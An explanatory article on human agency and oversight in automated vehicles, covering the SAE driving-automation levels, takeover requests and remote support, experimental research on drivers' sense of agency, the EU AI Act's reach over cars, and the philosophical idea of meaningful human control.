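# Human agency and oversight in automated vehicles: takeover requests, remote support and communication with passengers and pedestrians

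## Who is supposed to be in charge at each level of automation?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose hardware and software do some or all of the driving for a sustained period. In most such cars, the person in the driver's seat must still watch the road. In a few, that person may read or watch a film until the car signals them to take over. In a robotaxi, a taxi without a driver, nobody on board needs to know how to drive. Research on human agency and oversight in these vehicles is about what people can still decide, notice and correct when software controls the steering and brakes. It covers the people inside the car, remote support staff, and the pedestrians and cyclists who share the road with it.

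Engineers, lawmakers and journalists mostly sort automated vehicles by a scale of six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The scale comes from SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, which first issued it in 2014 as document J3016. Readers need three terms to follow the levels: the dynamic driving task, the operational design domain and fallback.

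### The driving task, its limits and its fallback

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), written with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives the fullest account of the terms. It defines the dynamic driving task as all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. This includes steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn, signals and gestures. A driver who waves a pedestrian across the road is therefore doing part of the driving task, and a system that takes over the whole task must do the same or use some substitute. Choosing the destination and departure time is not part of the task. SAE classes those choices as strategic, and no level of automation, not even Level 5, requires software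 to make them.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the conditions in which a system's makers designed it to work, including kinds of road, places, speeds, weather and times of day. SAE's examples include a system for motorways only, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction, and a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. The edge of an ODD is not always a fixed place. In another SAE example, a motorway system that needs visible lane lines reaches a short stretch where they have worn away. It can continue for a while by using a digital map or following the car ahead, but if the lines stay missing for longer, it has to request help from the person.

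Fallback is the response when something in the system or the vehicle fails, or when the vehicle leaves its ODD. A person or the system must then either keep driving or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, SAE's term for a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. When the system brings the vehicle to that stop by itself, the movement is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. SAE treats driving and fallback as separate abilities. A system may drive well in a traffic jam but have no safe way to respond when a radar sensor fails. Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether the system must be able to perform the fallback without a person.

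### Levels 0 to 5

| Level, with its 2021 name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who responds when something fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Driver and system, one part each | Driver | Driver |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System, under the driver's supervision | Driver | Driver |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System, within its ODD | System | Fallback user, after an alert or an evident fault |
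| 4, High Driving Automation | System, within its ODD | System | System |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | System, wherever a human could drive | System | System |

A Level 0 car can still have electronic aids such as automatic emergency braking and stability control. SAE does not count these as driving automation because they act only briefly. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, is Level 1 because it works continuously. A Level 2 system controls steering as well as speed. At Levels 1 and 2 the driver has to supervise, which in SAE's usage means watching both the system and the road and responding immediately to anything unexpected.

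From Level 3 upwards, the system is an automated driving system (ADS), SAE's term for hardware and software that can perform the whole dynamic driving task. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat is a fallback user ("fallback-ready user" in SAE's wording), who may stop watching the road but must take over when the system issues a takeover request. SAE calls the state of mind this requires receptivity, and distinguishes it from monitoring by pointing out that people notice a telephone ringing without having watched the telephone. SAE also expects the fallback user to feel the car pull to one side if a front tyre bursts, and to act whether or not an alert sounds. It does not expect a response if the glass falls out of a side mirror, because the loss is hard to notice and does not affect how the system drives.

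A Level 4 system must always be able to manage its own fallback. Some Level 3 systems can pull onto an empty hard shoulder by themselves, but SAE still rates them Level 3 because they cannot manage the fallback where there is no shoulder. A Level 5 system also manages its own fallback, and it is not limited to an operational design domain (ODD).

A level of automation describes the feature in use at a given moment, and one car may have features at several levels. For example, a car could offer Level 2 on a country road and Level 4 in a multi-storey car park. The person in the driver's seat would be the driver on the road but a passenger in the car park.

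SAE International revised J3016, its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), in September 2026. The new edition keeps the six levels but replaces their names with plainer descriptors. Level 3, formerly "conditional" automation, is now described as automated driving under defined conditions in which a human has to drive after an alert or an obvious malfunction. The descriptor for Level 4 ends with "human driving not needed to mitigate risk". SAE warns that these descriptors are aids to understanding and that the actual definitions are elsewhere in the document. ISO publishes its own version of the text, which in July 2026 was still the first edition of *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), so for now the two bodies describe the same levels in different words.

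### The same roadworks at three levels

Suppose a commuter is travelling along a motorway at 100 km/h. A kilometre ahead, cones close the right-hand lane, and temporary yellow lines cross the old white ones.

When a Level 2 system is on, the commuter is the driver and is responsible for handling the roadworks from the moment they come into view. The system may slow down for the traffic ahead, or it may follow the white lines towards the cones, and it is not required to warn the driver in either case. The driver has to see the cones, judge how the system is about to respond, and brake or steer if that response would be wrong.

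At Level 3, the commuter may be watching a film when the system detects that the road no longer fits its operational design domain (ODD) and issues a takeover request. Under SAE's definition, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds, during which the commuter has to look up from the film, work out what the cones mean and take the wheel. A commuter who sleeps through the alert has failed in a duty that a Level 4 passenger does not have. SAE allows for this failure, and the vehicle may have a last-resort function that brings it to a controlled stop in its own lane.

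At Level 4 the commuter is a passenger, even in the driver's seat, and may be asleep. If the makers included roadworks in the ODD, the car drives through them. If they did not, the car may prompt the commuter to drive, but the commuter is free to ignore the prompt because the system can reach a minimal risk condition without help. That could mean stopping on the hard shoulder or in the lane, so the car may not complete the trip, even though nobody inside has to intervene.

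A robotaxi in the same situation can also contact a remote person for help. In SAE's example, a Level 4 vehicle meets unannounced construction, and the remote person sends it a new path around the site. This is remote assistance, in which the person gives information or advice and the ADS does the driving throughout. If the remote person steers and brakes, SAE calls it remote driving and does not regard it as automation. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists this vocabulary for remote support among the main changes in that year's revision, along with a clearer line between Levels 3 and 4. The two changes are related because a system that relies on a person to take over the driving is a Level 3 system, even if that person is remote.

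### Agency and oversight

The commuter loses different things at each step, which the terms "agency" and "oversight" help to distinguish. Human agency is people's ability to decide and act for themselves, and human oversight is their ability to watch a system, understand it and intervene in what it does. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people from universities, industry and civil society, listed "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements for trustworthy AI in its 2019 ethics guidelines.

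Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, summarise what the group meant by agency and oversight. Agency means that an AI system should empower people and allow them to make informed decisions. Oversight means that people must be able to inspect the system's decisions, and the group described three arrangements for this. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision. A human on the loop intervenes during design and monitors the system in operation. A human in command oversees the system as a whole and can switch it off.

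Borg and colleagues then tried the group's follow-up checklist on SMIRK, a research prototype of car software that brakes in an emergency when it detects a pedestrian. SMIRK does not ask for the driver's approval, and the driver has no procedure for aborting its decision in the moment. Borg and colleagues classed it as human-on-the-loop and concluded that the developers, above all, needed training in how to exercise oversight. The brake was overseen by engineers reading logs rather than by the driver. Borg and colleagues also wanted the driver to know when SMIRK was inside its ODD, perhaps from a dashboard light, so that nobody would rely on it where it could not work.

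People can have a lot of agency with very little oversight, and the reverse. A robotaxi passenger chooses where to go and does as they please on the way, but could not say why the car has just changed lanes and has no means of stopping it from doing so. A Level 2 driver can overrule the car at any second. That driver's whole job is oversight, and the price is the freedom to do anything else. (Some philosophers and lawyers ask for more than either, under the name of meaningful human control, which also requires a person who can answer for what the vehicle does.)

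The way a vehicle at Level 3 or above divides responsibility affects several groups of people. Fallback users have to be ready to drive again, and their main difficulty is timing. Passengers, by SAE's definition, have no role in operating the vehicle, so any influence they have is over the journey. Remote staff advise vehicles from elsewhere, using cameras and a data link. Their work has become a distinct occupation. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme under SAE, published voluntary guidance on training, qualifying and assessing remote staff, as well as on their screen design and well-being at work. AVSC (2026) presented the guidance as a common baseline for companies, which previously had no shared baseline for this training.

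The pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers around the vehicle never agreed to use the system, and SAE does not count them among its human users. Its list consists of drivers, passengers, fallback-ready users, remote assistants and the dispatchers who send out driverless vehicles. SAE mentions pedestrians in its definitions only to specify that someone who signals their presence to a vehicle electronically does not become its remote driver. Yet a person at the kerb has to decide what to do about the vehicle without a driver's face to look at.

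### What is on the road in late 2026

Level 3 cars are rare. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that the BMW and Mercedes-Benz systems are available in very limited numbers, mostly on German roads, and that both companies are now retreating from them. Hands-free Level 2 systems, which leave the driver responsible, are spreading much faster. Regulation is nevertheless advancing. The first global technical regulation on automated driving won formal approval in June 2026, according to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026).

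Level 4 automation has developed in taxi services. *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a January 2026 guide to the levels in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, credits Waymo, a sister company of Google, with starting the first driverless taxi service at this level in 2020. Robotaxis now number in the thousands, most of them in American and Chinese cities. They remain Level 4 because each fleet operates only within an operational design domain (ODD). No system had reached Level 5 when the guide was published, and in August *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) explained why that level remains so hard to reach.

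### What the levels leave out

The main objection to the SAE levels is that they classify features and give little information about what a person can do. SAE acknowledges that the levels classify features, and that each level describes the role designers expect each party to play, regardless of what the parties actually do. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is neglecting the role of driver but, according to SAE, "still has the role of driver".

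In October 2025 a Changan saloon ran into the back of a broken-down lorry on an expressway in Jiangxi Province, China, killing a family of three. The car's driver assistance was on, but the car had failed to detect the lorry, and the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports the official finding that the primary causes were the driver's over-reliance on the system and distraction. Under SAE's levels, the driver was clearly in charge and should have been watching the road. The levels don't explain why an ordinary driver stopped watching, or whether most drivers would have done the same.

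The same problem is sharper at Level 3. SAE defines the fallback user as qualified, able to operate the vehicle and receptive to alerts, but the definition doesn't require anyone to test these assumptions. "At least several seconds" also describes the system, and may or may not be long enough for someone absorbed in a film. The numbering can make it seem that each higher level demands less of the person. Going from Level 2 to Level 3 removes the need to watch constantly but adds the need to resume driving suddenly, which could well be harder to do properly.

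In SAE's defence, it describes J3016 as a vocabulary, and the 2026 edition includes a notice that the document is not a safety standard. Lawmakers need a definition of a fallback user before they can assign duties to one. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a tenth-anniversary report from SAE, describes how J3016 began with technical terms and later expanded to recognise human roles.

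This is a sound defence of the taxonomy, but a weaker one of how people use it. Chinese carmakers advertised "L2.9" driving, a level that does not exist, until new national standards made such slogans useless. Specialists also misapply the levels. Borg and colleagues describe SMIRK as Level 2 automation, although it is an emergency brake, which SAE expressly excludes from the scale. If car safety researchers can misplace a system by two levels, a buyer has little chance of working out from a number when it is safe to look away.

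## What happens to the sense of agency when the car drives?

The sense of agency is the experience of causing one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. It is separate from the actual ability to decide and act, so a driver who is free to overrule the car may still feel like a passenger. Researchers study it in cars because they suspect that drivers who stop feeling that they are driving also stop paying attention, and then respond late or badly when they are needed. This suspicion is reasonable, but most of the evidence comes from assistance systems or from laboratory tasks that don't involve a car.

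### The comparator model

*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019), a review of the field, names the comparator model as the dominant explanation of the sense of agency. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also predicts what the person will see, hear and feel as a result. It then compares this prediction with what the person actually perceives. The event feels like the person's own doing if the two match, but a mismatch, called a prediction error, weakens that feeling. A similar mechanism may explain why people cannot tickle themselves: the brain has predicted the touch, so it feels weaker.

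Suppose a driver is holding the wheel still while the car drifts towards the edge of its lane. The driver's brain has sent no command to steer, so it predicts that the wheel and the view ahead will stay still. The lane-keeping system then turns the wheel a few degrees to the left, and the driver feels the wheel move and sees the view swing to one side. Neither sensation matches the prediction, so the correction feels like the car's. If the driver had been about to steer left anyway, the prediction would have been much closer to the result, and the driver might well have taken the whole movement as their own.

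The model explains people's sense of agency over their own bodies better than over the machines they use. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Wegner in which participants felt some control over another person's movements after hearing instructions that described each movement in advance. The participants had sent no commands to their own muscles, so their brains had no prediction of the usual kind to check. People also feel strong agency when they reach a goal, even if the small movements on the way did not go as predicted. Wen and colleagues therefore suggest that a driver's sense of agency depends on a higher-level comparison between where the vehicle goes and where the driver meant it to go. On that view, a system could alter every steering movement without reducing the driver's sense of agency.

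### How to measure a feeling

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people to rate it, for example by answering "How much control did you feel you had over the speed of the vehicle?" on a scale from 1 to 7. But people who notice a difference between two conditions tend to rate them differently, even when they felt equally in control in both. Asking also interrupts the driving, so experimenters usually have to wait until the end of a trial.

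The other common measure is intentional binding, which Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras of University College London first reported in 2002. People press a button and hear a tone shortly afterwards. When they press deliberately, they judge the press to be later and the tone earlier than when either happens alone. If someone judges the press 20 milliseconds too late and the tone 40 milliseconds too early, they perceive a 250-millisecond gap as 190 milliseconds.

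Many experimenters now just ask people to estimate the gap. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, used real gaps of 200, 400 and 800 milliseconds. Their 26 participants gave an average estimate of 271 milliseconds when they pressed a virtual button themselves and 308 when the button went down without them. Both averages are well below the true average of 467, and the binding is the 37-millisecond difference between the two estimates.

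Experimenters can measure binding without asking people about control. But the measure suits driving poorly because it needs a single action, a single effect and a delay between them, whereas a driver steers continuously and would find a delayed response disturbing. It is also noisy, so experimenters need many trials. For cars, Wen and colleagues propose instead introducing a small error in the car's path and seeing whether the driver corrects it. They expect a correction only from people who still feel agency and are watching for errors.

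### An aircraft task and a joystick

This line of research began with an experiment on aircraft automation. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) recruited 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA who had no particular skill at flying. Each watched a simulated aircraft follow its route until another aircraft appeared in the way. Resolving the conflict meant choosing a new heading, dialling it in and pressing a button to engage it. At the lowest level of automation, the participant did all three. At the second level, the computer chose the heading, and at the third it also dialled it in, so the participant only pressed the button. At the highest level, the participant just watched. A message showing whether the conflict was resolved appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after the command took effect.

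Participants estimated that delay after each of nine trials at each level of automation. After each set of nine, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. The estimates grew longer and the ratings fell with each step up in automation. Longer estimates also went with lower ratings within individuals, with an average correlation of −0.84. Automation made no significant difference to the estimates at the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds.

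The effect also appeared when participants acted themselves. At three of the four levels they pressed the same button with the same consequence, yet the delay seemed longer when the computer had done the choosing and dialling beforehand. Berberian and colleagues conclude that planning an action contributes to the feeling of having done it, which a comparison of predicted and actual results alone would not explain. The correlation deserves less weight than its size suggests. It rests on four points per person, and a weak correlation was very unlikely because both measures changed steadily with automation.

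Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, asked people to use a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar while a computer secretly removed part of their error. In a first group of 30, people felt more control when the computer removed 33 per cent of the error than when they had no help. In a second group of 30, ratings of control at 80, 85 and 90 per cent did not differ significantly from ratings without help, and fell below them only at 95 per cent and at full automation. People rated their own performance higher as the computer removed more of the error, even at full automation, when the joystick had no effect.

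Berberian's computer took over steps from people, while Ueda's improved the result of a movement that people kept making. The cursor disappeared if a participant stopped moving it for more than a second. The 90 per cent figure should not be taken as a limit for cars, because Ueda and colleagues expect the turning point to vary with the machine. They think it might be higher for a tanker, which responds so slowly that the result of any steering movement is hard to predict. At Level 3 or above, the user's hands are off the controls, which is closer to the top level of the aircraft task.

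### Assistance that matches what the driver wants

Some driving simulator experiments have found a loss of agency, and others have not. In a 2018 study by Yun and colleagues, described in a review by Wen and colleagues, people drove manually, with assistance and with full automation, and filled in a questionnaire about agency. Drivers reported significantly less agency with assistance than without it, even though it intervened only when the car was leaving the road. Wen's group later gave the difference between assisted and manual driving in its earlier work, apparently this study, as 0.60 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. *Handing over the Keys* interviewed 12 drivers who each completed two simulator sessions. They described a loss of agency and confidence with a car that monitored them and took evasive action when it detected danger.

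One explanation is that drivers notice these interventions and experience them as corrections. Wen, Yun and colleagues (2021), in *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, tested whether the loss of agency would disappear if the system did what the driver was about to do. Nineteen young men drove at about 60 km/h in a simulator. A few seconds into each trial, another car overtook, cut in 30 metres ahead and slowed at once from 80 km/h to either 46.8 or 28.8 km/h. Oncoming traffic blocked the other lane, so drivers could avoid a collision only by braking. In 20 of the 40 trials, the system began to brake 100 milliseconds after the other car slowed, whereas drivers in pilot tests had taken about 700 milliseconds.

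Agency ratings were nearly the same with and without the assistance, and above 5.1 out of 7 in every condition. When drivers had received help, they held a steadier speed afterwards, though not a steadier distance from the car in front, and rated their own driving more highly. Nobody crashed in either condition.

This is the best evidence that a car can assist drivers without reducing their sense of agency. However, the sample was only large enough to detect a drop about as big as the one in the earlier study, so a smaller drop could have gone unnoticed. More importantly, the participants did not know that the system existed, and it acted for less than four seconds at a time, so they may have taken the car's braking for their own. A 2017 keyboard experiment eases this concern somewhat, because a computer's help with a continuous task increased people's sense of agency even when they knew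 about the help. Nobody has shown that this holds for a driver who feels the brakes come on.

Other designers have tried to protect the sense of agency by giving people more information. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, had people avoid a cloud of moving dots by choosing left or right, with a computer choosing for them on some trials. In data from 34 people, binding was stronger when the computer displayed its confidence in each option. Morita, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Auditory Feedback for Enhanced Sense of Agency in Shared Control*, added sounds to a task in which people steered a virtual robot gripper with a computer's help. The sounds were meant to blur the difference between the operator's movements and the machine's, and they reduced the loss of agency at a medium level of automation. Blurring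 that difference is questionable in a car if the driver has to know who is steering.

*Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2022) shows that people can feel more responsible for an outcome without having more control over it. Participants pressed a key to stop a moving circle near a goal, knowing that in 86 per cent of trials it would stop by itself whatever they did. In half of those trials the circle flashed white when they pressed the key, and they then felt more responsible for stopping it. The flash showed that the key worked, but the key still had no influence on where the circle stopped. A dashboard light could presumably have the same effect on drivers without giving them any more control.

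### What is known about Level 3

All of the results so far concern people who were driving with help or doing something other than driving. Research on Level 3 has only recently begun to catch up. *Examining Drivers' Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026) is a simulator study with 33 participants on how passing control between driver and car affects the sense of agency. It also covers perceived danger, trust and whether drivers agree with the car's decision to hand over.

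Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Task-Based AR-HUD in Autonomous Driving*, tried to use a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road, to keep Level 3 users involved. The car offers small tasks, such as changing lanes or accelerating, which the user accepts or declines. Twenty people in a simulator in Changsha, China, watched driving videos with three versions of the display and rated each one. The version with tasks scored highest for engagement. Ratings of agency did not differ significantly between the three (p = 0.41), although the abstract states that the display significantly enhanced driver agency.

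That null result is weak. The degrees of freedom suggest that Sun and Zhao analysed the 60 sets of ratings as if they came from 60 different people, which makes a real difference between displays harder to detect. The participants were also watching videos, so they had no vehicle to feel in control of and never took over driving, although the paper's subtitle includes the words "takeover performance".

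*Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) interviewed users of Level 2 cars about what happens when the car hands back control, and their answers suggest what else the simulator studies may be missing. Some found the handovers predictable. Others described the car handing back control at the worst moment, for example as it came to a bend that the driver had not been tracking. A few had taken control by accident when they flinched and gripped the wheel. The system treats control as either on or off, but a driver resting a hand on the wheel is somewhere in between, and none of the rating scales above records that well.

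### Does binding measure agency at all?

Much of the wider literature on automation and agency relies on binding, so it matters whether binding is related to intention. Buehner (2012) argued in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* that binding comes from causation. He compared people who caused an event themselves, people who saw a machine cause it, and a baseline group who had no causal explanation for it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Causation Warps Our Perception of Time*, the baseline group expected the event significantly later than the other two groups. Whether the cause was a person or a machine made no significant difference. If Buehner is right, a driver who watches the car brake and then sees it slow down could show binding without feeling any agency.

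Suzuki and colleagues tested this further in virtual reality in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019). Participants wore a headset that showed a virtual hand and a button. In one condition they pressed the button themselves. In another, the virtual hand pressed it while their real hand lay still, and they felt a vibration on the finger as if they had pressed it. In the last, the button went down with no hand involved. Anil Seth, one of the researchers, reports in NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019) that binding was as strong when the virtual hand pressed the button as when participants did, and weaker when no hand was involved. Even so, people in a follow-up reported more agency when they had really pressed the button.

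Wiesing and Zimmermann then failed to reproduce this. They suspected that the original participants, who met short and long gaps in random order, had drifted towards guessing a middling value, and that this had hidden the effect of intention. They therefore presented the gaps in blocks. The average estimate was 335 milliseconds with the fake hand, 308 for a button that moved alone and 271 for a real press. If only causation mattered, seeing a hand press the button should have shortened the perceived gap, but it lengthened it. Two further experiments, one of them an attempt at an exact replication, also failed to reproduce the 2019 result.

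Wiesing and Zimmermann conclude that intention drives binding. Their data certainly count against explaining binding by causation alone, but a real press differs from a fake one in more than intention, because the person also feels the finger move. Seth's group had admitted that it could not rule out the influence of this sensation in its own design. In older work, Haggard's team made people's muscles twitch by magnetic stimulation of the brain, and the gap seemed to lengthen, as *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* recounts. Supporters took this as a sign that binding needs intention. Critics in *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* reply that the result fits causal inference better, and that the effects of intention found in experiments were rather small. Even if binding depends on action, it may not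 come from the comparator. *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* found no sign that binding depends on the brain's predictions about movement.

Binding alone is therefore weak evidence about agency. Berberian's conclusion still holds because the ratings fell as well. The driving studies used questionnaires and ratings instead of binding, and these have their own biases.

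### Does losing the feeling change what people do?

*The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) is the clearest attempt to connect automation, agency and behaviour. It reports three experiments with a standard gambling task, in which each pump of a virtual balloon earned a little money, but the player lost it all if the balloon burst before they stopped. Fifty-five students took less risk with automation. They averaged 17.0 pumps on the balloons that survived when they pumped by hand, and 14.8 when the computer pumped and they only decided when to stop.

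In the second experiment, the computer did all the pumping, and 43 students had varying control over how it started. Their agency ratings rose from 3.8 out of 7 when the pumping started by itself to 5.1 when they could start it by pressing any key at any time. The average number of pumps also rose, from 20.5 at the highest level of automation to 21.7 at the second lowest. In a statistical model, the sense of agency accounted for the whole effect of automation on risk-taking. In the third experiment, 51 students received warnings that the balloon was about halfway to bursting. The warnings appeared for 20, 50 or 80 per cent of balloons, and both agency and risk-taking were higher when they were more reliable.

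The claim that agency caused the risk-taking is weaker than the statistics make it look. Players rated their agency after each balloon, so a long, profitable run could have raised the rating just as easily as a stronger sense of agency could have prolonged the run. In the second experiment, the condition with the most agency did not differ significantly in risk-taking from any of the others. In the third, players who got more warnings had a good reason to keep pumping regardless of their sense of agency, and most of the warnings' effect in the model did not go through agency.

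Taken at face value, the results also contradict the usual worry that automated driving makes people take more risks, because less agency made people more cautious. Chen and Zhang note that some driving studies have found riskier behaviour with high automation, and mention overtrust and a lighter mental load as possible reasons. A balloon player who has lost the feeling of control can stop early and keep the money, but for a driver, doing less may be the wrong response.

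The argument about takeovers is roughly that automation weakens agency, people attend less to things they don't feel they control, and inattentive drivers respond late. Each step has some support. In the laboratory, people monitor objects they control more efficiently than other objects. Drivers using cruise control brake later in an emergency than drivers who control their own speed, and the delay is greater for older people. In an experiment on automatic emergency braking that Wen's group cites, the drivers whose system missed half of the hazards stayed most engaged, and none of them crashed. Many drivers with more sensitive systems crashed when the system missed a hazard.

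None of these findings isolates the effect of the sense of agency. The review attributes the late braking under cruise control to drivers not having a foot ready and to the time it takes to switch tasks, and the drivers with sensitive braking systems may simply have trusted them. Automation that lowers the sense of agency usually also frees the hands, feet and eyes, and freeing any of them could lengthen the takeover time, the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input. Berberian's group wrote in 2012 that it would test whether systems that give a stronger sense of agency also produce better performance. That question still has no convincing answer for takeovers at Level 3.

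A proper test would change drivers' sense of agency without changing the automation, perhaps with something like Nakashima and Kumada's flash, and then measure how they take over. Researchers have at least begun to record feelings and behaviour in the same drivers. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in a simulator whose steering automation failed without warning. The drivers either shared the steering with the system through forces on the wheel or traded control with it. Both arrangements are partial automation rather than Level 3.

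At Level 3, a strong sense of agency is not obviously a good thing while the system is on. A fallback user who is watching a film is right not to feel like the driver, because the system is driving. Someone who did feel in charge would have mode confusion, a false belief about who is driving. The fallback user needs an accurate sense of agency to return within seconds of taking back the wheel.

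## Can a person still oversee the car, and who answers for it?

### Which kinds of oversight remain

The European Commission's 2019 guidelines describe three arrangements for human oversight: a human in the loop has the most power to intervene, a human on the loop mainly monitors, and a human in command decides whether to use the system at all. The guidelines cover AI in general and acknowledge that intervening in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. It is impossible with an automated driving system (ADS), because the system corrects its steering and speed many times a second, and a fallback user who is watching a film cannot approve any of those corrections.

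At Level 3 the user keeps some command, since they decide when to switch the system on and can take the wheel back whenever they like. But they are hardly on the loop, because they don't have to monitor the driving at Level 3. The manufacturer's engineers do that instead, mostly by reviewing recorded data afterwards.

A Level 4 passenger commands little beyond the journey. In a robotaxi fleet, the operating company is in command, while its engineers and remote staff are on the loop. A privately owned Level 4 car would have no operating company, so the owner and the manufacturer would have to share command in some way. Command would be harder still at Level 5. The people in charge of a Level 4 fleet can keep it off certain roads or bring it in when it snows, but a Level 5 system has no operational design domain (ODD) to adjust, so the people in charge of it would have to rely on testing beforehand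 and on the power to withdraw the system. The expert group anticipated this trade-off and asked for more testing and stricter governance wherever people can exercise less oversight.

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". A car that steers itself well but needs someone to watch the road is therefore not self-driving in British law.

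### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The 2019 guidelines were voluntary, but Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, notice their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it.

Article 14 does not apply directly to an ADS. Under Article 2(2), only a few articles of the AI Act apply to high-risk AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Section B of Annex I. Those laws include the EU's main regulation on vehicle type approval (the official check a model must pass before sale) and its General Safety Regulation for vehicles. Two of the articles that do apply, Articles 107 and 109, require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI safety components under the two vehicle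 regulations.

Article 14 reaches cars only through future technical rules, and "take into account" is a weaker duty than "comply with". The Commission could reasonably decide that a stop button and a remote operator are enough for a robotaxi, or that a Level 3 car needs something more. The digital omnibus, its November 2025 proposal to amend the Act, would mainly postpone the high-risk duties and still treat vehicles separately. Oddly, Article 14 fully covers AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, which is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but does not directly cover the cars in that traffic.

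There is a case for treating vehicles separately, since vehicle law already provides for approval authorities, test procedures and recalls. A second set of rules for the same braking system might place contradictory demands on the manufacturer. Article 14 also depends on an overseer who can interpret what a system is doing and step in, which doesn't fit a car with nobody in it.

### Meaningful human control

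Some philosophers think a system can be under human control even if no one can step in. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a precise meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) by setting two conditions, tracking and tracing.

The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A car that meets this condition brakes when there is good reason to and doesn't when that reason is gone. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, give examples of reasons ranging from the general wish not to injure anyone to the wish for a comfortable ride. Reasons can be proximal, belonging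 to a particular driver at a particular moment, or distal, coming from designers, lawmakers or society at large.

The tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand both what the system can and cannot do and that other people may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This person need not be the driver. Calvert and colleagues mention the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The pilots did not know that a new automatic control system was on board, so nobody could trace its behaviour to them under this condition.

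Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 90 km/h on a motorway and a lorry has broken down in its lane. The car issues a takeover request 100 metres from the lorry and holds its speed. The user looks up from a film, and the car hits the lorry four seconds after the request.

The car fails the tracking condition because it responded to the lorry by alerting a person when it should have slowed down. Everyone concerned had the same reason to avoid the lorry, and the car had evidently detected something, since it requested help. Firm braking on a dry road, at 6 metres per second squared, would have stopped it in about 52 metres. If it had braked at once but detected the lorry only 40 metres away, it would have responded to the right reason too late. The fault would then lie elsewhere, and the engineers would have to explain why they let the car drive too fast to stop within its detection range.

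Tracing is harder to settle. The user probably didn't know that the system might keep its speed while waiting for an answer, and could do very little in four seconds. Calvert and colleagues cite a finding that takeover times range from 2 to 26 seconds. An engineer who had watched the system do this on a test track would meet the first test, and would meet the second if the company had made that engineer answerable for the decision to sell it. But if the sensor supplier, the software team and the managers each knew only their own part, as may have happened, the tracing condition fails even if everyone did their job. A sentence in the owner's manual declaring the user responsible would not change that.

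### Can anyone measure it?

One objection is that neither condition sets a threshold. Tracking requires a response to "relevant" reasons, but a passenger late for a flight and a resident on the street have different reasons, and the definition does not rank them. Tracing depends on what people understand, which is difficult to establish even in court. A manufacturer could claim to meet both conditions, and an inspector would have no agreed way to check.

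*Human behaviour with automated driving systems* (Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to quantify human control by counting what drivers need to be able to do. For a newly qualified European driver in an ordinary car, it listed 128 skills needed for a driving test, 254 rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, and 65 behaviours for unfamiliar situations, taken from advanced driving courses. At Level 2, the skills fell to 114 and the rules to 250, but the behaviours for unfamiliar situations rose to 81. At Level 3, the counts could only be ranges, such as 43 to 114 skills, because the fallback user sometimes has to drive.

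Those ranges capture the difficulty of Level 3 rather well, because the same person may need very few skills for an hour and then nearly all of them at once. But the count is a crude measure of control. It gives checking the oil the same weight as merging into traffic, and it doesn't show whether the car responds to anyone's reasons.

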